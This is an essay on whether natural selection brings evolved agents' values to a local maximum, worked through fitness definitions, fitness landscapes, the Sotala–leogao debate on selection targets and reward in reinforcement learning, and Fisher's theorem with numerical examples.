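# Natural selection, fitness and values: whether evolved agents sit at a local maximum of any value set

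## Selection, fitness and value sets: the terms of the question

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others do. Over long periods it has produced animals that want food, warmth, mates and the safety of their young, and humans who also want things like justice, fame or a quiet life. Since the same process produced eyes and wings that work remarkably well, one might suppose that these wants are well made too, and that they must be the best within reach by some measure. In the language of optimisation, the supposition is that evolved agents sit at a local maximum of some value set, where a value set is any function that ranks agents or outcomes as better or worse. The ranking could be by total happiness, by honesty or by one person's private ideals. To assess the supposition, we first need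 to define several terms, especially "fitness".

### Variation, heredity and differential reproduction

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population changes. In a 1985 version, which the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin called the three conditions both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection.

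His simplest example is two bacterial strains that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. Suppose the fast strain divides every 20 minutes and the slow one every 30, and a flask starts with 100 cells of each.

| Hours | Fast strain | Slow strain | Fast strain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 2 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 3 | 51,200 | 6,400 | 89% |

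The variation here is the difference in division time, and the heredity is the fact that daughter cells divide at their parent's pace. Without that heredity, a fast cell's daughters would be as likely to be slow as fast, so quick division would still give a cell more daughters but would no longer make fast cells more common in the population. Lewontin points out that scarcity plays no part in this. Darwin reached his theory through Malthus's work on overpopulation, but competition for something in short supply is not integral to the argument. The argument doesn't require genes either, only a correlation between parent and offspring, which can arise from chromosomes or from culture. This matters for values because people pass on many of theirs by teaching.

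### Fitness and its kinds

Fitness is a variant's expected contribution of copies to later generations. Biologists use the word for several different quantities, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*.

Absolute fitness, in their account, is the expected number of surviving offspring an individual produces over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares variants with one another. If a variant with relative fitness *w* makes up a share *p* of the population, and the population's average relative fitness is *w̄*, then the variant's expected share in the next generation is *p* × *w* / *w̄*. This formula applies to the flask if one counts by the hour. If the slow strain's relative fitness is 1, the fast strain's is 2, the average at the start is 1.5, and the fast strain's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2 / 1.5,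 or 67 per cent.

*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains that absolute fitness bears on whether a population will die out, and relative fitness on whether a new mutation will take over. If an antibiotic is added to the flask, the fast strain might shrink every hour to 80 per cent of its numbers and the slow strain to 40 per cent. The fast strain's hourly growth factor is still twice the slow strain's, so its share rises exactly as before, even though the whole population is heading for extinction.

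Fitness comparisons also depend on the unit of time. Every cell in the original flask leaves two daughters, so the strains are equally fit per generation, and the fast strain's advantage comes entirely from its shorter generations. Smith and colleagues make the general point with birth and death rates. An organism that gives birth at rate 0.2 and dies at rate 0.1 leaves two offspring in an average lifetime, and its lineage (the ancestor and all its descendants) grows at rate 0.1. If both rates double, the organism still leaves two offspring in an average lifetime, but its lineage grows twice as fast.

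Inclusive fitness also counts a variant's effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help at her sister's nest, and three more chicks survive there as a result. By the ordinary count she has lost one chick. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so by the inclusive count she has gained one half (−1 + ½ × 3 = +½). A heritable tendency to help in this way can spread even though the helpers themselves have fewer young.

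All of these are expectations, and actual outcomes can fall short of them by chance. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered a new mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring from 1 to 1 + *s*. When *s* is small, the mutation has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction, so one with a 5 per cent advantage is lost about nine times in ten. Smith and colleagues add that the chance of survival is even lower if offspring numbers vary widely between individuals, and they conclude that no single number captures evolutionary success even in a model this simple.

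A variant's fitness is also relative to its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

"Survival" is therefore loose shorthand. Selection was at work in the first flask even though no cell died. In the standard model of an annual plant, every adult dies at the end of the season, and the variants differ only in how much seed they leave. Selection favors staying alive only to the extent that it leads to reproduction, either one's own or that of relatives.

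### Scoring by a specified objective

A cattle breeder who measures each cow's milk and breeds only from the best milkers also changes a population by letting some variants reproduce more than others. A programmer does the same by starting with a hundred slightly different image classifiers, testing each on the same 10,000 labelled photographs, keeping the ten with the most right answers, making copies of those ten with small random changes, and repeating the process. Unlike natural selection, both cases have a specified objective, which is a measure fixed in advance that somebody uses to score the variants and decide which to keep.

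Biologists also build such processes as models. In *Embodied Computational Evolution*, an individual's score is how well it moves. The experiment tested every combination of eleven mutation rates and eleven rates of error in reading the genes, and in all 121 combinations average performance soon rose above that of the randomly generated starting population. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* uses a simpler score, the proportion of an individual's traits that match an ideal list written by the modellers, so seven matches out of ten earn 0.7. Genotypes with higher scores are more likely to supply members of the next generation.

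Both papers call the score "absolute fitness", and here the vocabulary misleads. In these models the score comes first and the copying follows from it. In the flask there is only the copying, and fitness is a figure that a biologist works out from the rates at which cells divide and die. One way to see the difference is to ask what a person could edit. The programmer can replace "moves far" with "moves quietly" in a line of code and leave everything else as it was. The flask has no such line. An experimenter can change the broth, and different cells may then divide faster, but that alters the conditions of life and not a target. (Whether fitness might still deserve the name of an objective is a matter of real dispute, and the conceptual arguments come next.)

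### Local maxima and the fitness landscape

A local maximum of a function is a point from which no available small change increases the function's value. Whether a point is a local maximum therefore depends on both the function and the set of small changes available, as an invented example with two genes shows. Each gene comes in two forms, written with a small or a capital letter, and each of the four combinations has a fitness and a separate score for how contented its bearer is.

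| Combination | Fitness | Contentment |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 4 |
| Ab | 0.9 | 6 |
| aB | 0.9 | 3 |
| AB | 1.2 | 5 |

If a small change means altering one gene, ab is a local maximum of fitness, since both of its neighbours score 0.9, but if a change may alter two genes at once, it is not, because AB scores 1.2. Under either rule, ab is not a local maximum of contentment, since changing one gene leads to Ab, which scores 6.

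The phrase excludes nothing unless the function is named. For any agent, one can define a function that scores all agents by how many of its traits they share. That agent then gets the highest possible score. (This is the matching rule of the mutational robustness model, with the agent itself as the ideal.) A function that gives every agent the same score also works, because no change can improve the score. So every evolved agent is at a local maximum of some value set, as is any object that never evolved, such as a brick. The claim has content only if somebody names the value set beforehand, on grounds other than that the agent sits at its peak.

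For fitness, biologists have a standard picture. A fitness landscape is a map that assigns a fitness to each genotype or combination of traits, with neighbours one small change apart, so that good combinations appear as peaks and bad ones as valleys. Armand Janet, a French engineer, drew fitness curves with peaks and valleys in 1895, but the picture owes its influence to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who presented it in 1932. Wright held that the surface must be very hilly. The reason, as *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (2012) sets out, is epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on which others are present: genes that are adaptive in one combination are likely to be maladaptive in another. The table above has this property, since A lowers fitness beside b and raises it beside B. Selection tends to push a population uphill, and a population on a minor peak has no uphill step left to take,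 even if a far higher peak stands across the valley. Wright saw the escape from such peaks as the central problem of evolution. (Population geneticists have found that selection does not always carry a population even to the nearest top.)

Wright drew the fitness landscape with two unlabelled axes, though he reckoned a real one would need about 9,000 dimensions. A more serious problem for the present question is that the heights depend on which kind of fitness one plots. Smith and colleagues modelled a plant whose seeds either germinate in a given year or wait in the soil. One year in twenty is a drought in which seedlings leave no offspring, so a variant whose seeds all germinate at once dies out in the first drought. For a variant arriving in an empty habitat, long-run average growth was highest when about 80 per cent of seeds germinated each year, but the chance that the lineage would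 last at least 20 generations was highest at a much lower rate. Two reasonable measures of fitness therefore had peaks in different places, though the modelled populations were very small, to make chance effects easy to see.

The heights may also shift as the population changes. Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The textbook example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which Hawks fight over a resource, while Doves share it with each other and give way to Hawks. Suppose the resource is worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 4.4. When one opponent in ten is a Hawk, a Hawk gains 1.68 per encounter on average and a Dove gains 0.9. When nine in ten are Hawks, a Hawk loses 0.88 on average and a Dove gains 0.1. Which of the two is fitter therefore depends on the mix of opponents.

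### Three readings of the claim

The claim that selection brings values to a local maximum can mean at least three things. Suppose a woman worries a good deal about her standing among her neighbours, and that differences in how much people worry about this are partly heritable. The nearby alternatives to her are women much like her who worry a little more or a little less.

On the fitness reading, the claim is that her values maximise her fitness among the nearby alternatives, so if she worried slightly more or slightly less, her expected contribution to later generations would be lower. She need not care about that contribution or ever have thought of it. She may instead pursue a proxy, something that went with fitness in the past, as good standing perhaps went with allies and food. The claim therefore has to specify an environment, since the answer may differ between a modern city and the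 ancestral environment, meaning the past conditions under which selection shaped the trait. It also has to specify whose fitness is meant, because a trait that makes a particle inside a cell fitter than its rivals can kill the organism. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but a mould left with only the abnormal kind dies.

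On the outside-value reading, the value set depends on neither the woman's descendants nor her opinions. It might be happiness, or moral truth if there is such a thing. The claim is that she does better by it than any slightly different woman would. To test this, we have to specify whether the function ranks agents or outcomes. Her worry might make her less happy than a calmer woman but kinder to the people next door, so she would score lower on her own happiness but higher on the whole street's.

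On the own-standards reading, an agent's values are the best of the nearby alternatives by her own standards. This can be trivially true. If her standards are just her present wants, almost any change to them will look like a loss, much as a keen sailor expects that caring less for the sea would mean less sailing. The claim becomes substantial when her standards include views about what is worth wanting. She may think her concern with the neighbours is petty and wish she had less of it. Her values are then not at a local maximum by her own standards, whatever their effect on her fitness.

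If one of these claims is true, the others may still be false. A dread of strangers might once have kept people alive while making them miserable, and a person who has it may wish they did not. That would be a peak of fitness but not of anything else mentioned here. A contented monk who has no children, does nothing for his relatives' children and would not change his vocation even slightly may be at a peak by his own standards, and perhaps by happiness as well, with a fitness close to zero.

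## Conceptual arguments: does natural selection have an objective?

Evolutionary psychologists have given good reasons to reject the idea that animals pursue fitness itself and want whatever best serves it. One might expect them to do so if nature selects for fitness the way a cattle breeder selects for milk. It is harder to settle whether fitness counts as an objective at all, and part of that disagreement is about words.

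### Organisms as executors of adaptations

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. An organism executes it by doing whatever the trait makes it do, whether or not that still helps it reproduce. Their reason, in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot directly fit an individual's behaviour to a particular situation. It can only make a mechanism more common, and only if that mechanism did well on average across many past lives.

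Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that present conditions do not explain why an organism is built as it is. An animal's behaviour suits its surroundings either by luck or because past selection built the mechanism behind it and the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to that mechanism. On their research centre's website, they add that measuring people's reproductive success in modern environments does not test an evolutionary hypothesis.

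Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, took up the claim in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, using the taste for sugar and fat as his example. He describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more food like what she just ate. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people with this circuitry got more calories and left more descendants. The circuitry has not changed since, but a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky traces the steps from wanting chocolate to eating it, gaining weight, getting fewer dates and reproducing less. The later steps are conjecture, but the argument depends only on the taste persisting where it no longer helps.

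The alternative view can be tested against everyday eating. If taste buds tracked fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, as the LessWrong Wiki points out. Appetite does adjust a little, since hunger fades after a meal, but that adjustment is itself an old mechanism, and people can easily overeat cheap cheeseburgers despite it.

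One critic compared the slogan to saying that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, executes instructions and doesn't maximise anything. Deep Blue maximises its prospects on the board by executing instructions, so the critic argued that the slogan confuses two levels of explanation. This seems fair as far as it goes, but the two descriptions of Deep Blue agree even in positions nobody has met before because its instructions include calculating which move is best. A taste bud doesn't calculate how food affects the number of descendants, so where chocolate is cheap the two descriptions make different predictions, and only the description of the mechanism correctly predicts what people eat.

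Another commentator suggested that selection did not produce animals that work out their own fitness and act on the answer because such animals would usually have done worse. A dragonfly's brain is too small to hold the concept, and a bigger brain would need space and energy that a dragonfly cannot spare. Even a human who reasoned about descendants would, for most of our history, have made too many mistakes, and a built-in liking for sweet things would have served her better. On the fitness reading of the local-maximum claim, then, an animal that pursued a handful of proxies might have been at a peak of fitness in the ancestral environment because it did not try to calculate. Tooby and Cosmides's slogan is consistent with that possibility, and rules out only the inference from "this want spread by raising fitness" to "this animal will do what raises its fitness now".

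### Sotala's moths and bacteria

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, made the stronger claim in 2023 that selection has no constant target for animals to pursue or miss. On his account, selection favours different traits in different circumstances, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them at the time.

He imagines someone who keeps 100 peppered moths and likes pale ones. For simplicity, a single gene has a light form, B1, and a dark form, B2. Each moth carries two copies, and B1 makes up 0.6 of all copies at the start. The keeper breeds from every moth that looks pale enough to her.

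| Genotype | Moths | Share that look pale enough | Breeding moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 75% | 36 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 50% | 8 |

Suppose each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), each carrying one copy of the gene. The B1B1 moths supply 3,600 copies of B1, the B2B2 moths supply 800 of B2, and the mixed moths supply 1,800 of each. B1 goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and B2 from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Since 5,400 of the 8,000 copies are B1, its frequency rises from 0.6 to 0.675. If she keeps to the same rule and the moths mate at random, average fitness also rises, because about 84 in every 100 moths of the next generation would look pale enough, compared with 80 in this one.

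Sotala finds it odd to say that the keeper was optimising the moths' fitness. She was optimising for paleness, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much her choices favoured one form of the gene over the other. Whichever colour she picks, the form of the gene that produces it becomes the fitter one. If she had preferred dark moths and reversed the percentages, B1's fitness would have been 30 and B2's 42.5, B1's frequency would have fallen to about 0.51, and average fitness would still have started to rise.

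The arithmetic is the same when the selection comes from birds eating moths. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until factory soot blackened some cities, where dark moths then became common because birds overlooked them. When the pollution cleared, most moths were pale again. Sotala describes this as selection for paleness, then for darkness, then for paleness again.

His bacteria go through a similar reversal without any change in their physical environment. Some strains make a toxin that kills other bacteria and an antidote that protects the producers, and making both takes energy.

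| What most cells make | What the spreading variant makes | Why it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Toxin and antidote | Its toxin kills the defenceless majority |
| Toxin and antidote | Antidote only | Every survivor is immune, so the toxin is wasted effort |
| Antidote only | Neither | Nobody makes the toxin, so the antidote is wasted effort |

After the last step the population is defenceless again and the cycle restarts. Selection has favoured making the toxin and then favoured not making it. If evolution works like this, Sotala argues, we have no reason to expect minds that pursue fitness. We should expect minds that pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as sex, having children and protecting them, and he thinks that people mostly still do. (Contraception, infanticide and sperm donation all bear on whether he is right about that, and the evidence on them comes from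 field and demographic studies.)

### Leogao's reply and the Go program

The commenter leogao accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. leogao argued that in nature the environment determines which colour is favoured. Wild moths turn dark when darkness helps them survive and reproduce, and pale when paleness does, so survival and reproduction explain a series of shifts that a list of colours leaves unexplained. For the keeper's moths, the causation runs the other way, because she could pick "pale" or "dark" at random and then arrange the moths' environment so that moths of that colour were fitter.

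Washing the soot off every tree in the district could test this difference. The wild moths should become paler over the generations, while the keeper's moths should keep changing in whatever direction she chooses. Sotala is right that the same equations cover both populations. But the equations take as given how often each kind of moth breeds, and predicting the effect of the washing requires knowing why some kinds breed more often than others.

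Another participant offered a way to reconcile the two descriptions. When animals move from a cold region to a warm one, selection favours long fur and then short fur. One could equally say that it favoured a single conditional trait all along, which is to grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Some animals do have such a trait. If we extend the conditions to every situation an animal could meet, the complete list of what to do in each becomes another way of describing fitness. No genome could hold that list, and the parts that go unused for long enough decay. So the target may be constant in this sense, even though selection only ever builds parts of the list.

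Sotala and leogao also disagreed about a comparison with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go. Early in training, leogao suggested, a tactic may earn reward because it beats weak opponents, then stop earning it once every opponent knows the defence. The winning tactics change, but training rewards winning throughout. Sotala answered that the bacteria are different because selection favours making the toxin and then not making it, as if a program's training rewarded winning until the program won consistently, and then rewarded losing. But leogao replied that winning positions also look different against different opponents, much as surviving looks different among different hazards. Sotala disagreed, because the winner holds more territory in every winning position.

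On the bacteria, leogao seems to have the stronger argument. Making a toxin corresponds to a tactic. Rewarding losses would correspond to selection that favoured cells *because* they left fewer copies, which is a contradiction in terms. But this also gives Sotala some support. A programmer could edit AlphaGo's training to reward losing, whereas no one could make selection favour leaving fewer copies. The constancy that leogao sees in nature is therefore partly a matter of definition.

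Sotala also argued that training consistently shaped AlphaGo towards one kind of final position, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of wants, some closely tied to reproduction, such as wanting children, and others less so, such as wanting to make art. leogao doubted that AlphaGo has any general drive to win, and guessed that it has many separate habits for separate situations. Sotala thought this likely too, but expected the habits to tend towards one kind of outcome because the reward did. Neither had evidence from inside the program, and leogao said the question would be hard to resolve without better ways of looking inside it.

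### Fitness and reward as measures of strength

The idea that fitness is a measure is much older than this exchange. Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, examined four major definitions of fitness and argued that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection. Geneticists often express that intensity as a coefficient. If we set the fitness of B1 in the keeper's moths at 1, then B2's is 32.5 / 45, or about 0.72, and the coefficient of selection against B2 is 1 − 0.72, or 0.28.

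This is also why, according to Kimbrough, one can state the theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. His version makes three claims: if some genes reproduce more than others for reasons other than chance, and nothing cancels the effect, the population's make-up changes; this has often happened; and it accounts for most of the world's species. The first claim is true by definition, but the other two could be false, so the theory is not a tautology. "Selection favours the fittest" is a tautology if "fittest" just means "leaving the most offspring". Most biologists avoid this by defining fitness as the expected number of offspring, which an early accidental death does not lower.

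In the discussion of Sotala's argument, the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a parallel claim about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. He pointed to the update rule of a standard algorithm, REINFORCE, which in words is:

change in the program's settings = learning rate × return × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

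The return, which is the reward that the program collects from that step onwards, enters the rule only as a multiplier. If the program turns left, a return of 2 strengthens turning left twice as much as a return of 1 would, and a negative return weakens it. Pope concluded that reward measures the strength of an update and is not what training selects for. He argued that one should predict what a program will do by looking at the actions that training reinforced.

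In population genetics, relative fitness multiplies a variant's present share, so selection cannot spread a variant whose share is zero, however high its fitness. Kimbrough reports that Sewall Wright made the same point, arguing that selection cannot change gene frequencies where only one kind of gene is present. REINFORCE likewise directly raises or lowers the probability only of actions the program has tried. Selection can at most favour the best of the desires that arose, so if no ancestor ever had a steady desire to maximise descendants, selection could not have spread one, even if it would have been useful.

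Even if reward is a multiplier, it can still influence where training leads. Whoever writes the reward function decides which actions get a large multiplier, and rewarding right turns instead of left ones will produce a different program. Another reader objected to applying the term "reward function" to evolution at all, because fitness and reward play different roles and the shared name assumes a similarity that needs to be argued for. Another asked what it would mean for Pope's view to make a false prediction. It seems trivial that people have the traits that selection favoured. The claim that they will keep those traits in new environments is less trivial, and experiments on trained systems are needed to find out how far it applies to AI.

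### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that helps separate the causal questions here from the verbal ones. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates it. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. For example, if all the round marbles in a batch are red and all the square ones are some other colour, a filter with round holes lets only red marbles through, but they get through because they are round. The filter selects for roundness, and the selection of red marbles is a by-product.

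In the keeper's cages there is selection for looking pale to her. If B1 also happened to lengthen the antennae, there would be selection of long antennae but not for them. In the sooty wood there is selection for darkness, though nobody chooses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this could not happen in nature. He argued that selection for a trait requires either a mind that chooses or laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature supplies neither, since neither big nor small is better in general. Sober replied that such generalisations leave out the environment. Biology has plenty of generalisations that specify it. One, due to R. A. Fisher, is that in a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection favours parents who produce equal numbers of each over parents who produce more daughters.

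Sober concedes that selection for an even sex ratio and selection for altruism have little of substance in common as causes, but he argues that the same laws describe the effects of selection whatever its source. He compares this to gravity and electricity, which have separate laws but both obey *F* = *ma*. If Sober is right, Sotala's changing list of causes is compatible with leogao's view that something general runs through it. Neither view requires natural selection to have an objective, because a process can follow general laws without having one.

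The distinction also shows a limit to fitness as a measure. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, revisits a case of Sober's in which type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators, and the two dangers exactly balance. To use invented numbers, suppose that out of 100 animals of each type, disease kills 30 As and 10 Bs, while predators kill 10 As and 30 Bs. Sixty of each survive. If they also breed equally well, their fitnesses are equal, so no selection is taking place under a definition that requires fitness differences. Jeler argues that this is wrong, because resistance to disease and resistance to predators both affect who survives. If the predators disappeared, 70 As and 90 Bs would survive and B would start to spread, which no one could predict from the equal fitnesses alone.

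Real animals come close to this. Jeler describes a laboratory study by Candolin of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect whose males have a claw-like segment, the pala, on each front leg. Large palae hindered males competing for females, while large bodies helped them. But big males tended to have big palae, so there was no net selection on pala size. In such cases, fitness reflects only the net effect of opposing pressures. The same could be true of a want. Worrying about their standing might help a person gain allies but make them lose sleep, and they could be at a peak of fitness because the two pressures happen to balance there.

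But "selection for" does not always pick out a single property. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) recounts how philosophers of mind have used the distinction to settle what a mental state represents, and how Goode and Griffiths attacked that use. The taste for sugar shows the difficulty. Liking sweetness led our ancestors to eat sugar, which gave them calories, which helped them to have children. We could say that selection was for liking sweet things, for getting calories or for reproducing. These are steps in one causal chain, so someone who names an early step does not contradict someone who names a later one. Much of the dispute over whether selection "really" targets colour or survival seems to be of this kind, and both sides compute the same 0.675 for the keeper's moths.

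Predictions do depend on how tightly an evolved drive is tied to particular behaviour. In leogao's view, drives lie on a spectrum. Breathing is at one end, where the goal is hardly distinct from the act. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other end, and they leave a person to reason out what to do. These drives can produce unprecedented behaviour when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could hope to eradicate a disease, but then people wiped out smallpox within a short time, without evolving any new drive. Sotala agreed about the behaviour but stressed that the motive was familiar, since people in the distant past would have understood at once why anyone would want a magic that destroys a disease for ever. Both would forecast what people will do in a new environment from the drives people have and how much those drives leave to reasoning. The forecast is the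 same whether one calls fitness the objective of selection or a measure of its strength.

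## Population genetics: does selection carry a population to a peak of fitness?

Selection might bring populations to peaks of fitness whether or not fitness counts as its objective, and many biologists assume that populations do reach such peaks. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes three ecology textbooks that start from this assumption, but he reports that most population geneticists doubt whether anyone can justify it. The fitness reading of the local-maximum claim depends on whether the assumption is true. If populations often stop short of a peak, or never stop changing, the fact that a want evolved doesn't show that a little more or less of it would have made its owner less fit.

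### Four claims about maximisation

Birch separates four things that "selection maximises fitness" could mean.

| | At a stable equilibrium | In the direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: the mean is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably moves the population towards a higher mean |
| Fitness of individuals | MAX-C: every individual has the fittest feasible phenotype | MAX-D: selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

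An equilibrium here is a state in which gene frequencies have stopped changing, and a phenotype is the set of traits an organism has, including its behaviour. One of the claims can be true while another is false. For example, a population's mean fitness might rise for a long time and then stop short of a peak, or it might fall while each member does as well as it can.

### Fisher's theorem and a single gene

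The best-known argument that selection raises mean fitness comes from R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. For a population with separate generations, the theorem is:

Δ_F w̄ = σ²_A / w̄

Here *w̄* is the population's mean fitness, and Δ_F *w̄* is only part of the change in that mean from one generation to the next. The numerator σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness. To calculate it, a geneticist approximates each genotype's fitness as a sum of separate contributions from its genes, called their average effects, and measures how much these sums vary across the population. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness can't fall.

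The formula holds exactly for the flask of fast and slow bacteria. Their relative fitnesses are 2 and 1, so with equal numbers the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The formula gives a rise of 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. An hour later, two thirds of the cells belong to the fast strain, and the mean has risen by that amount, to 1.67.

The flask is an easy case because daughters are copies of their parents and each strain's relative fitness stays fixed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that whenever these conditions hold and there is no mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the initial types remain. These may still be well below a peak, since a better variant one small change away may never have arisen. Mutation supplies such variants, but it also produces harmful ones. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) shows that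 the change in mean fitness then has a mutation term as well as a selection term, even on a constant landscape.

Sexual reproduction causes a different difficulty. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects its carrier against it, while two copies cause severe anaemia. If A is the ordinary form of the gene and S is the sickle form, illustrative fitnesses are 0.9 for people with AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. If S makes up a share *q* of all copies and people mate at random, a copy of A has an average fitness of 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*, and a copy of S has (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/9, and selection brings *q* to that value whether it starts above or below it.

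| Genotype | Fitness | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 79.0% |
| AS | 1.0 | 19.8% |
| SS | 0.2 | 1.2% |

Mean fitness at equilibrium is about 0.911, the highest possible under random mating at any value of *q*, so MAX-A, the claim about the population's mean, is true here. But MAX-C is false, because about 80 per cent of people lack the fittest genotype. Individuals differ greatly in fitness, but a copy of A and a copy of S do equally well on average, so the additive variance is zero and selection no longer changes the allele frequencies.

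Breeding from AS people alone wouldn't help, because a quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS, and mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775. Selection would then raise it back to 0.911, but the share of people with the fittest genotype would fall from 50 per cent to about 20. That also contradicts MAX-D. If a gene for anxiety worked like this, with one copy producing the most useful amount, most people would permanently be either more or less anxious than was best for their own fitness.

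### How selection can lower mean fitness

With the sickle-cell gene, selection at least brought mean fitness to a maximum. It may not do so when individuals affect each other's fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose that individuals meet at random and inherit their choice from a single parent, and that payoffs are numbers of offspring. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator's fitness is 3*x* and a defector's is 1 + 4*x*, which is always higher.

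| Cooperators | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | – | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Once a few defectors have appeared, selection alone lowers mean fitness from almost 3 to 1. This contradicts both MAX-A and MAX-B. Yet every individual in the final population is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which Birch regards as a meaningful kind of maximisation and the main attraction of MAX-C over MAX-A.

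*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) attributes the difference between the two examples to symmetry in their fitnesses. The fitnesses in each example can be written as a grid, with a row for each type and a column for each type it may be paired with. Fisher's theorem, read as a claim about the whole change in mean fitness, holds only when this grid is symmetric, meaning that each type gets from a pairing exactly what its partner gets. A and S meet this condition because two genes in the same body share that body's fitness, but a defector and a cooperator do not, because the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0 when they meet.

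Concern about social rank could well be a prisoner's dilemma. A woman who worries slightly more than her neighbours about her rank may gain allies at their expense, but if they all worry more, their ranking stays the same and they all sleep worse. Selection could then bring each woman's values to a peak of her own fitness, given how much her neighbours worry, but not to a peak of the group's fitness, because all the women would have more surviving children if they all worried less.

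### The part of the change that Fisher's theorem covers

Fisher knew that mean fitness can fall, and even constructed an example himself. George Price in 1972, and Warren Ewens from 1989, explained how his theorem could be true all the same. On their reading it covers only a partial change, the one that would result from the new gene frequencies if every gene kept its old average effect. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) writes the total change as

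Δw̄ = b · Δp + p′ · Δb

where *p* stands for the gene frequencies, *b* for their average effects and *p*′ for the frequencies in the next generation. Fisher's theorem is about the first term, and says nothing about the second.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how different the two terms can be. When 90 per cent of the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 2.7, defectors have a fitness of 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. One generation later only 84 per cent cooperate. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.11, to 3.00, which is the rise the theorem gives. But because there are more defectors, the two fitnesses have dropped to 2.52 and 4.36. This lowers the mean by 0.19, so the actual mean is 2.82. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes the same pattern in a population that is becoming more selfish. He attributes the gain to natural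 selection and the loss to what Fisher called deterioration of the environment.

Birch rejects that division. Selection multiplied the defectors, so the loss they cause is also an effect of selection, and a sum that omits it can't show that selection pushes mean fitness upwards. The philosopher Samir Okasha had suggested a more careful version, in which selection raises mean fitness in a constant environment. This is true only if "environment" includes the mix of genes in the population. Birch replies that where genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection can't act without changing that mix. Okasha's version therefore amounts only to the claim that mean fitness rises in the simple cases, which nobody disputed.

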